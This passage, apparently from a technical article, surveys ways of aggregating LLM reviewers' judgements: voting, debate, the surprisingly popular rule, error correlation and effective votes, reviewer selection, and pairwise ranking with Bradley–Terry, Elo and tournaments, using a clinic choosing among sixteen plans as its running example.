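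Some newer methods use the reasoning in the solutions as well as the count of answers. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a small model trained to study several solutions and produce a final answer. The model can draw on a minority solution or combine correct steps from different ones. It beat majority voting on four sets of competition problems.

The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges the steps that solutions share and finds the points where they diverge. A model then compares the competing steps at each point. On problems where only a minority of solutions were right, which a majority vote gets wrong by definition, the method recovered the right answer for 65% in a set of school maths problems and 82% in a set of contest problems. Across all problems, where the method can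 also overturn a correct majority, the average gain over voting was about 3 percentage points. The tests used small models, with at most eight billion parameters.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Another popular method is multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds before a final vote. Choi and colleagues compared debates among five agents with a vote on five independent answers to find out how much of the benefit came from the discussion. They used seven benchmarks and two small models, and tried three ways of organising the debate, each with two, three or five rounds.

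| Model | Single answer | Best debate setting | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These averages over the seven benchmarks favour voting, but for Qwen the advantage comes entirely from two benchmarks of arithmetic and school maths questions. On pure arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with only 76% for the debate setting with the best overall average. Across the other five benchmarks, that debate setting was ahead by about one point with Qwen, while voting was ahead by about one and a half points with Llama. Longer debates generally did not help. When every agent could read all the others, going from two rounds to five lowered the average for both models.

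Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent starts with some strength of belief in every possible answer and draws its response in proportion to those strengths. After reading the other responses, it adds one unit of belief to an answer for each agent that gave that answer. Suppose all agents start with 60% of their belief in the correct answer. On average, 60% of the responses they read will be correct, so the average belief after the update is still 60%. A martingale is a process like this one, whose expected next value equals its present value.

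In any one debate, chance pushes the group towards one answer, and later rounds reinforce it. The agents come to agree more without becoming more accurate on average. Because they have influenced one another, a vote after the debate no longer combines independent opinions, as an early vote would.

This model assumes that agents count their neighbours' answers and ignore the arguments for them. If an agent recognised a valid proof, the model's prediction would fail and belief in the correct answer would grow. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens with real LLMs. Choi and colleagues improved debates by giving correct responses more influence than incorrect ones, but that requires some way of telling which responses are correct.

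Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied discussion among reviewers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a scientific or technical development, and judges decided which statement was true. The accuracy of human panels rose from 46% before the debate to 65% with a weighted vote after it. No form of voting or deliberation significantly improved the accuracy of LLM panels, even with larger panels.

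In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave way more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, even when the correct ones had reported more confidence. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. The experiment had about half of the judges start from a mistaken belief, which puts them near the point where voting helps least. For a run like the clinic's, it still seems sensible to collect the reviewers' votes before they see one another's opinions, since a program can add a discussion afterwards but can't make the reviewers independent again.

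### Rescuing a correct minority

If most voters share a mistake, a better rule would have to pick the answer given by the few who are right. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed one in 2017, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each voter answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted.

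The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is better known. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through a version in which 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% of the group will agree. The other 20% know the answer and know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, but only 80% vote yes. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly selects it.

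The rule needs voters to answer honestly and predict the others' answers without bias. Most importantly, some voters must know the truth and realise that others do not. If nobody knows, there is no particular reason to expect the surprising answer to be right. Biased predictions can also make the rule reject a correct majority. For example, if all voters expect 90% agreement on the correct answer and it gets 80%, the rule chooses the wrong one.

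Repeated samples from one model fit these assumptions poorly. Minority and majority answers come from the same model and usually differ by chance, so there may be no informed group to find. A group of different models could include an expert minority, but tests have been disappointing.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were all about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But their calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 21% to 32% lower, so they may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to double-check than for choosing the verdict.

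Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no stable benefit either. On their 100 factual questions, the rule stayed within about two points of a majority vote for every model, sometimes above and sometimes below. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time when they pooled all five models. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because the models' individual answers were wrong at least 70% of the time, so reversing a simple majority would also have scored well. They also found that models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. They suggest using such predictions to flag questions that need a search or a human check.

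Ai and colleagues explain why the rule can do worse than a simple vote when models are fairly accurate. Their version predicts each model's vote from how often the models have agreed in the past. Suppose two models are always right and two others guess between two options. The two accurate models always agree, so each one's vote is fully predictable from the other's, and their agreement counts as unsurprising. When both guessers pick the wrong answer, the vote is tied at two each and the rule selects the guessers' answer. It is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

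They therefore propose an inverse rule, which compares each answer's votes with the number expected if the models had answered differently. In the example with two perfect models, it is always right. On their three datasets, it beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The rule gives more weight to agreement between models that usually agree, which helps when those models are the accurate ones. But a lone model that answers Harrisburg would lose to several that regularly agree and all answer Philadelphia, so the rule can't do what Prelec and colleagues set out to do.

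## How many independent votes a panel of models holds

Under the jury theorem, if nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. Real panels fall somewhere in between. A panel's *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters who would provide the same information as the panel.

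### Measuring independence

The measurement needs a set of items with known answers, such as pairs of candidates where one is clearly better. Every reviewer judges every item, and the tester writes down a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct judgement. The tester then compares the reviewers' lists two at a time. If one reviewer is wrong on a share a of the items, another is wrong on a share b, and both are wrong on a share c, the correlation between their errors is:

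correlation = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items, and the correlation between their errors would be zero. If both are wrong on 17%, the correlation is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.38.

The last step is to average the correlations over all pairs of reviewers, which gives ρ, and to use a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. For k reviewers:

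effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If each reviewer's error has variance v, the average error of k correlated reviewers has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, and the average error of n independent reviewers has variance v/n. The formula for the effective number comes from setting these two variances equal and solving for n.

Nine reviewers with an average correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding reviewers soon stops helping because the denominator grows almost in proportion to the numerator. At the same correlation, five reviewers count as 1.95 votes and a hundred count as 2.52, while the upper limit for any number of reviewers is 1/ρ, or 2.56. The clinic's three reviewers would count as 1.68 votes at this correlation.

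The effective number doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. For three voters with the same accuracy p and the same correlation ρ, Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, derives this formula:

majority accuracy = p × (p + ρ(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ)

When each voter is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the majority of three independent voters is right 78% of the time. That falls to 72% if the voters have a correlation of 0.391, and to 70% if they are identical. The formula behind the 72% figure assumes a particular spread of easy and hard questions, because pairwise correlations alone do not determine how often all three voters fail together.

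### Nine reviewers, about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a short story. Each item in these three datasets had been labelled by a hundred people, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two responses to a request, which is close to what reviewers do in ensemble selection. Each test used 1,000 items.

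To find out how well independent voters would have done, Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty. He then simulated votes in which the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
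| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Nine independent voters (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The majority vote scored 7 to 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent votes. It also scored lower than the best single model on three of the four datasets and about the same on MNLI.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the models had voted independently. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split votes, where the majority was right only 63% of the time.

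Hard items would cause some correlation between reviewers' errors even if the reviewers had nothing else in common. Kohli tested for this by shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which lowered the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty was measured by how much the hundred people disagreed, so the test would not account for items that are easy for people but hard for models.

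Some of the models' "errors" may also be defensible readings. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on average 35% of annotators had given the panel's answer to those items. Disputed labels can't explain most of the result, because the panel still held only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It held even fewer on RewardBench, where the correct answers weren't decided by annotator vote.

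People did better by the same measure, scoring 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets with human labels. This comparison is approximate because Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the pooled labels, and those same labels defined the correct answers.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the effective number on MNLI, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

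Weighting the votes did not help much either. One method estimated each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and another weighted the models by their measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. A third used the measured correlations to give less weight to models that make the same errors. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

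Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third vote from such a panel. This is mathematically too strong, because the formula describes an equally weighted average. If two reviewers share an error, subtracting a fraction of one reviewer's score from the other's can cancel it. But the weights have to be estimated from limited data, and the AlphaNLI result shows how easily that can go wrong.

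### Larger panels and other tasks

Adding more models does not seem to add many independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models gave 1.97 effective votes on items from MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't show that adding reviewers does harm.

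Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, which matters more when a task has no single right answer. On the three datasets, the 32 models' votes matched the views of a hundred people about as closely as the votes of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A panel's effective size therefore depends on what the panel is meant to estimate.

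The broadest evidence covers models answering questions rather than reviewing answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, but shared errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause.

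In the same paper, grading models against another model's answers overrated models less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong where the grader had made a mistake. Reviewers in ensemble selection can likewise share errors with the model that wrote the candidates, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't expose those errors.

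Zhang found an extreme case in daily trading advice. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave "buy" or "sell" calls on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In the 177 cases where all three made a call and the outcome was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were worth only 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model, while independent voters would have reached 64.9%. The errors were so closely correlated because nearly all the calls were "buy", so the models were wrong together when a stock fell. A panel whose reviewers approve almost every candidate would have the same problem.

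Even a different type of reviewer may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM reviewers with "decision models", another kind of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when prompted with warnings about that model's known weaknesses. The paper lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot show which of them are responsible.

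### When a panel beats a single reviewer

These results seem to conflict with a well-known argument for panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then a common choice of reviewer, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The reviewers marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect using reference answers. The table shows their agreement with human markers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

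| Reviewer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about a seventh as much. Its ranking of models was also closer than GPT-4's or any single member's to the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses.

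But GPT-4 was a weak judge to compare the panel with. It did worse than every panel member on two of the three datasets, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge instead of comparing each answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The best panel member alone would have beaten GPT-4 by nearly as much as the panel did, so most of the panel's advantage came from having better reviewers for this task.

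Kohli reconciles the two papers by saying that panels beat the average reviewer but lose to the best one. This is broadly right, although the panel tested by Verga and colleagues narrowly beat its best member on two of the three datasets. On Kohli's MNLI items, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the 15-model vote scored 84.3%, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best.

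Voting cancels some of the errors that reviewers don't share, which makes the panel more accurate than its average member. It also counts the weakest reviewers' votes as much as the strongest's. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much the reviewers differ in accuracy. The MNLI models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 72%, and the vote was about as accurate as the best model. The Colombian law models ranged from 58% to 91%, and the vote was much less accurate than the best model.

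For reviewers who give scores, the variance formula gives a rough rule for when one reviewer beats a panel. The average score of nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.391 has 1/2.18, or 46%, of a typical reviewer's squared error. A single reviewer has to have a squared error below that level to beat the panel. For three reviewers with the same correlation, the level is 59%.

The best reviewer is also hard to identify in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, below the majority vote's 72.0%. Without labelled items from the task, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a weak reviewer. In Kohli's data, 200 to 300 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes. Identifying the best reviewer can take more, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 300 items is uncertain by about five points either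 way.

### Choosing reviewers that add information

Choosing models from different developers, which is the usual advice, makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's MNLI test, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a developer's models and 0.39 across developers. The three most correlated pairs, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93, probably because the strongest models fail on the same hard items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found a small effect, with a shared developer raising agreement on errors by only about 7 points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other.

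Giving the reviewers different evidence or tools could do more, because it changes the information each one has. One of the clinic's reviewers could receive the attendance records, another the staffing costs and a third the results of a patient survey. The Colombian law study indirectly supports this, since several of its hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models' training. Reviewers who all lack the same document can't make up for it by voting. The study recommends grounding answers in authoritative sources, but it tested every model without internet access or tools, so the size of the gain is unknown.

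Presenting the same material differently is a weaker substitute. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one model at a time. Some judgements changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new judgements still correlated more strongly with the other models' errors than random changes of the same kind would have.

Panel members can also be chosen by what they add to the panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that when errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model with different errors can add more. The paper's method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. Estimating that reduction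 requires labelled items.

On yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions, a panel of the five most accurate of twelve models, four of them from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0%. The method instead picked two OpenAI models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that panel had an error rate of 16.3%. On the general exam MMLU, the method's panel of four had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 15.0% for the four most accurate models. These gains are small. The best single model had an error rate of about 17% on the medical questions and 15% on MMLU.

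A rule that penalised models for giving similar answers did worse. It added weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3% on the medical questions. No choice of members can remove a cause of error that all available models share. At the average correlation Turkmen and colleagues estimated, their formula gives an error rate of 18% even for an unlimited panel of models that are each right 75% of the time.

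Li and colleagues searched their pool of 32 models for better panels of five and seven. They started with the most accurate models, replaced at most two, and found panels with both higher accuracy and greater diversity on all four datasets. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points when they chose the most diverse of the improved panels, and by 0.7 to 2.7 points when they chose the most accurate. For panels of five, they compared about 3,600 combinations and measured the improvement on the same items, so part of the gain is probably luck.

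When Douven fitted weights to 15 models' forecasts, the size of a model's weight also correlated with the independence of its errors (rank correlation 0.48), but hardly at all with its accuracy. Nine models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The weighted combination had a mean squared error of 0.241, against 0.313 for a simple average. But answering 50% to every question would give an error of 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from correcting overconfidence.

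### Working with the errors that remain

Once the panel is fixed, a program can try to estimate the reviewers' shared error and remove it. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses the whole table of scores to measure how closely each pair of reviewers' scores move together after allowing for the other reviewers. It separates direct links between a few reviewers from broad patterns that a hidden factor could explain, such as quality or a preference for long answers. It then identifies one factor as quality and weights each reviewer by how strongly that factor affects the reviewer's scores.

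Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. This result depends on quality being the strongest factor, which CARE assumes by default. A small set of human ratings can identify the right factor instead, and would be a sensible precaution for a task like the clinic's. Kohli expects such methods to run into the same limit as other weighting schemes but did not test CARE.

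A program can also compare solutions at the points where they diverge instead of counting votes, as the method by Yang and colleagues does. On school maths problems where only a minority of solutions was right, this method picked the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for an LLM that read the full solutions and chose among them. When the majority was right, the method kept the right answer 97% of the time on school maths and 92% of the time on contest problems. It also used about 45% fewer tokens than the LLM that read the full solutions, because it compared only short passages.

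The benefit shrank as the models improved. On school maths, the gain over majority voting was 3 to 4 percentage points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest model tested, for which majority voting was already right more than 92% of the time. The clinic could adapt the idea by asking reviewers to settle a specific disagreement between two plans, such as whether most patients miss appointments because they forget or because they can't get there. The method can't help if every candidate rests on the same mistake, because the candidates then don't disagree about it.

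## Turning reviewers' judgements into a ranking

To rank the clinic's sixteen plans, the program needs reviewers to judge the full texts. It can ask each reviewer to score every plan, score several criteria separately, pick the better of two plans, or put the whole list in order. These formats differ widely in cost, and each tends to produce different errors.

### Four formats

In the simplest format, the reviewer scores each plan separately. Each prompt contains the request, one plan and a scale, so sixteen plans take sixteen calls per reviewer. The reviewer sees no other plan for comparison, and models tend to use only a few of the scores on the scale, so plans of similar quality often tie.

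A rubric divides the score into parts. The clinic might ask for marks from 1 to 5 on likely effect, cost, ease of introduction and fairness to patients without mobile phones, and then average them. One call can return all four marks, so the number of calls stays at sixteen. The average can take seventeen different values, which should reduce ties. A rubric works badly if it omits something important or requires distinctions the reviewer can't make.

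*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested rubrics on the work of AI research agents, which search for information and write reports. For each test, an editor model inserted one known fault, such as a misattributed source, into a copy of an agent's report or working record. A reviewer succeeded if it scored the original above the faulty copy. When reviewers scored short passages of the reports, a rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 23% to 57% and GPT-5.4's from 35% to 55%. When they scored single steps of the working records, a rubric made almost no difference for these two models and lowered the success rate of the smaller Qwen3-32B from 34% to 21%. Scoring passages or steps separately beat scoring the whole text in every comparison, but it takes more model calls.

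In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer reads two plans and picks the better one. Sixteen plans form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Models often favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so careful developers show each pair in both orders, which takes 240 calls per reviewer.

Ranking the whole list takes only one call, but the reviewer has to compare sixteen plans at once, and their order in the prompt can affect the result.

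### Circular preferences

Pairwise comparisons may also fail to fit any ranking. A reviewer might prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by having two older models compare three systems' responses to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular for 4% of instructions when the three systems differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular for 21% to 23%, however close the systems were. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular.

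These circles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. This averaging helps when ranking whole models, but the clinic has only one request.

Circles also make it risky to compare every plan only with one fixed reference plan, even though this would take just fifteen calls. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking changed with the choice of reference. They recommend comparing all pairs and fitting a model to the results.

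### Bradley–Terry and Elo

The usual model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each candidate a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one candidate beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, and a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose reviewers prefer A to B in 9 of 12 comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C in 8 of 12 (odds of 2 to 1). A is stronger than B by ln 3, or 1.10, and B is stronger than C by ln 2, or 0.69. The difference between A and C is 1.79, so the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, although no reviewer has compared them.

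If reviewers did compare A and C and the results disagreed with this prediction, no set of strengths would fit all the results exactly. The program then picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable, by maximising this sum over all pairs:

Σ (times i beat j) × ln P(i beats j)

If reviewers compare every pair of plans equally often, the model gives the same order as counting wins. It is more useful when some pairs have never been compared, because it accounts for the strength of each plan's opponents. A plan that has won all its comparisons has no finite best estimate of its strength, so programs usually add something like an imaginary draw for each plan.

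Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on another scale. A difference in strength becomes a rating difference when multiplied by 400 / ln 10, so A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 120. Elo also has a simple rule for updating ratings after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted chance of winning, and K scales the rating change. Suppose three plans start at 1000 and K is 32. A beats B when each has an expected result of 0.5, so A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B then beats C. B's expected result was 0.477, so it gains 16.7 points and C drops to 983.3. If C now beats A, A ends about two points behind the other two, even though every plan has one win and one loss. The same three results in a different order could have left another plan last.

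*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) calls this property path dependence. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the three plans equal strengths, so it is the better choice once all the comparisons are complete. Elo is convenient when new candidates keep arriving and the program needs a current rating for each.

### Making do with fewer comparisons

A knockout tournament finds a winner among sixteen candidates with fifteen comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used knockouts to choose among answers to maths problems, and accuracy rose with each elimination round. But one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. If the best candidate wins each match with probability 0.8, it survives all four rounds only 41% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts per match would raise this to 64% if the verdicts' errors are independent. The survey *Preference-based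 Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a knockout method that is guaranteed to find a winner close to the best from noisy comparisons, assuming that preferences are not circular.

Swiss tournaments, which also come from chess, eliminate no candidates. Each round pairs plans with similar records, so most later comparisons are between plans of similar quality. Four rounds among sixteen plans take 32 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that three rounds among eight players, with no upsets, correctly identify first and last place but don't fully order the middle. A short Swiss tournament is therefore better suited to choosing one plan than to finding the clinic's best four, since fourth and fifth place are harder to separate.

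For very small groups, the Swiss system saves no comparisons. In *Reconstruction* (2026), four models each proposed a research hypothesis, and the hypotheses were compared over three rounds. This took six matches, the same number as comparing all pairs. As safeguards, the two models whose hypotheses are competing don't judge the match, and the other two each judge it in both orders. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares all pairs in groups of fewer than five and switches to a Swiss schedule for larger ones.

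*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more targeted schedule. It compares random pairs until every candidate has had a minimum number of comparisons, then uses the remaining comparisons for pairs that have similar scores and have not yet been compared. In each comparison, the reviewer marks both candidates from 1 to 10, and the result is weighted by the gap between the marks divided by 9, the largest possible gap. A candidate's score is the total weight of its wins divided by the total weight of all its comparisons. For example, if a candidate wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is therefore 6/7, or 0.86, compared with 0.5 if both results counted equally.

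With sixteen candidates, Singh and colleagues used between 16 and 48 comparisons. On programming and maths problems, this method selected correct answers up to 10% more often than scoring each candidate separately. It also did better when both methods used the same total number of calls. The models reviewed their own answers in these tests, so the results may differ for a panel of other models.

Random comparisons at the start help with Elo ratings too. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* reports simulations in which making half the comparisons between random pairs and the other half in Swiss rounds worked best on average. Later rounds of a run can save more comparisons because the surviving candidates are already ranked. Xu and colleagues place each new candidate by binary search, comparing it with one near the middle of the ranking and then moving up or down. Placing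 one new plan among sixteen this way takes about four comparisons.

### High agreement, poor choices

Before trusting a reviewer, testers often check how closely its scores correlate with reference scores across many requests. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading. Landesberg took 5,000 user requests from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and each response also had a reference score that stood in for its true quality.

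Over all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Among responses to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest score picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Landesberg also measured *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the reviewer achieved:

recovery = (quality of the reviewer's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best candidate − quality of a random choice)

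The result was 21%. In other words, selecting among four responses gave about a fifth of the improvement that perfect selection would have given.

The two correlations differ because some requests get better responses than others. Suppose four answers to an easy request have true scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7, and four answers to a hard one have true scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2. A reviewer gives every answer to the easy request an 8 and every answer to the hard one a 3. The reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the true scores, but they don't show which answer to either request is best. In Landesberg's data, differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. This variation doesn't help the clinic choose among plans for a single request.

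Ties were another cause. Although GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, it used only about twenty different values, and two responses to the same request had the same score 66.5% of the time. In 99% of a subsample of 500 requests, at least two responses tied for the top score, so the program had to choose between them at random.

Landesberg tested five other reviewers on a shared set of 500 requests.

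| Reviewer | Correlation overall | Correlation within a request | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation overstated every reviewer's performance, by varying amounts. Landesberg roughly estimates that 50% recovery in best-of-4 requires a correlation of about 0.4 within requests.

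The choice of test candidates matters as much as the choice of measure. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, though it had become no better at telling good responses apart. A pilot with 24 requests instead used four samples from a single model, as many real runs do. GPT-4.1-mini's overall correlation in the pilot was 0.70, but its recovery was 2%. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but it suggests that similar candidates are especially hard to choose between.

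### Whether comparisons solve the problem

Landesberg then had GPT-5 directly compare the responses in 7,000 pairs, which it had also scored individually. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. When GPT-5 had given two responses the same score but their reference scores differed, it nearly always chose one in the direct comparison, and the choice was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect. Accuracy was 94% for pairs with a large difference in quality and 66% for pairs with a small one.

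These gains come from choosing between two responses, and 500 of the pairs included an obviously bad response. In a stricter test, the reviewer scored four responses to each request and also compared all six pairs. Over 100 requests, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26% with scores and 12% with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. Over 40 requests, GPT-5's recovery was 80% with scores and 69% with comparisons. Comparisons did better in a larger analysis of 3,741 requests, raising recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost none of those requests had all six comparisons.

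The small samples probably explain part of this disagreement. GPT-5's single scores achieved 80% recovery in one test and 21% in another, so neither figure is a safe guide to a new task. Singh and colleagues' positive results with up to sixteen candidates come from tasks where an answer is right or wrong, and their reviewers gave marks as well as choosing a winner. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters most. Comparisons seem to reveal preferences that don't show up in single scores, but they won't necessarily improve the final choice.

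*Time to REFLECT* found a similar drop from pairs to larger groups. Its best reviewers scored the original above a single faulty copy in only 46% to 55% of cases, depending on the type of material. A tie counted as a failure, so these figures do not mean that the reviewers did no better than chance. Accuracy fell further when the original had to receive the highest score in a group with four to seven faulty versions. The drop was largest for the long working records and smaller for the final reports.

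Some of this drop is arithmetic. A reviewer that is right in 90% of comparisons would get five in a row right only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. Accuracy on pairs therefore overstates how often a reviewer will find the best of many candidates, even if its accuracy on each pair stays the same.

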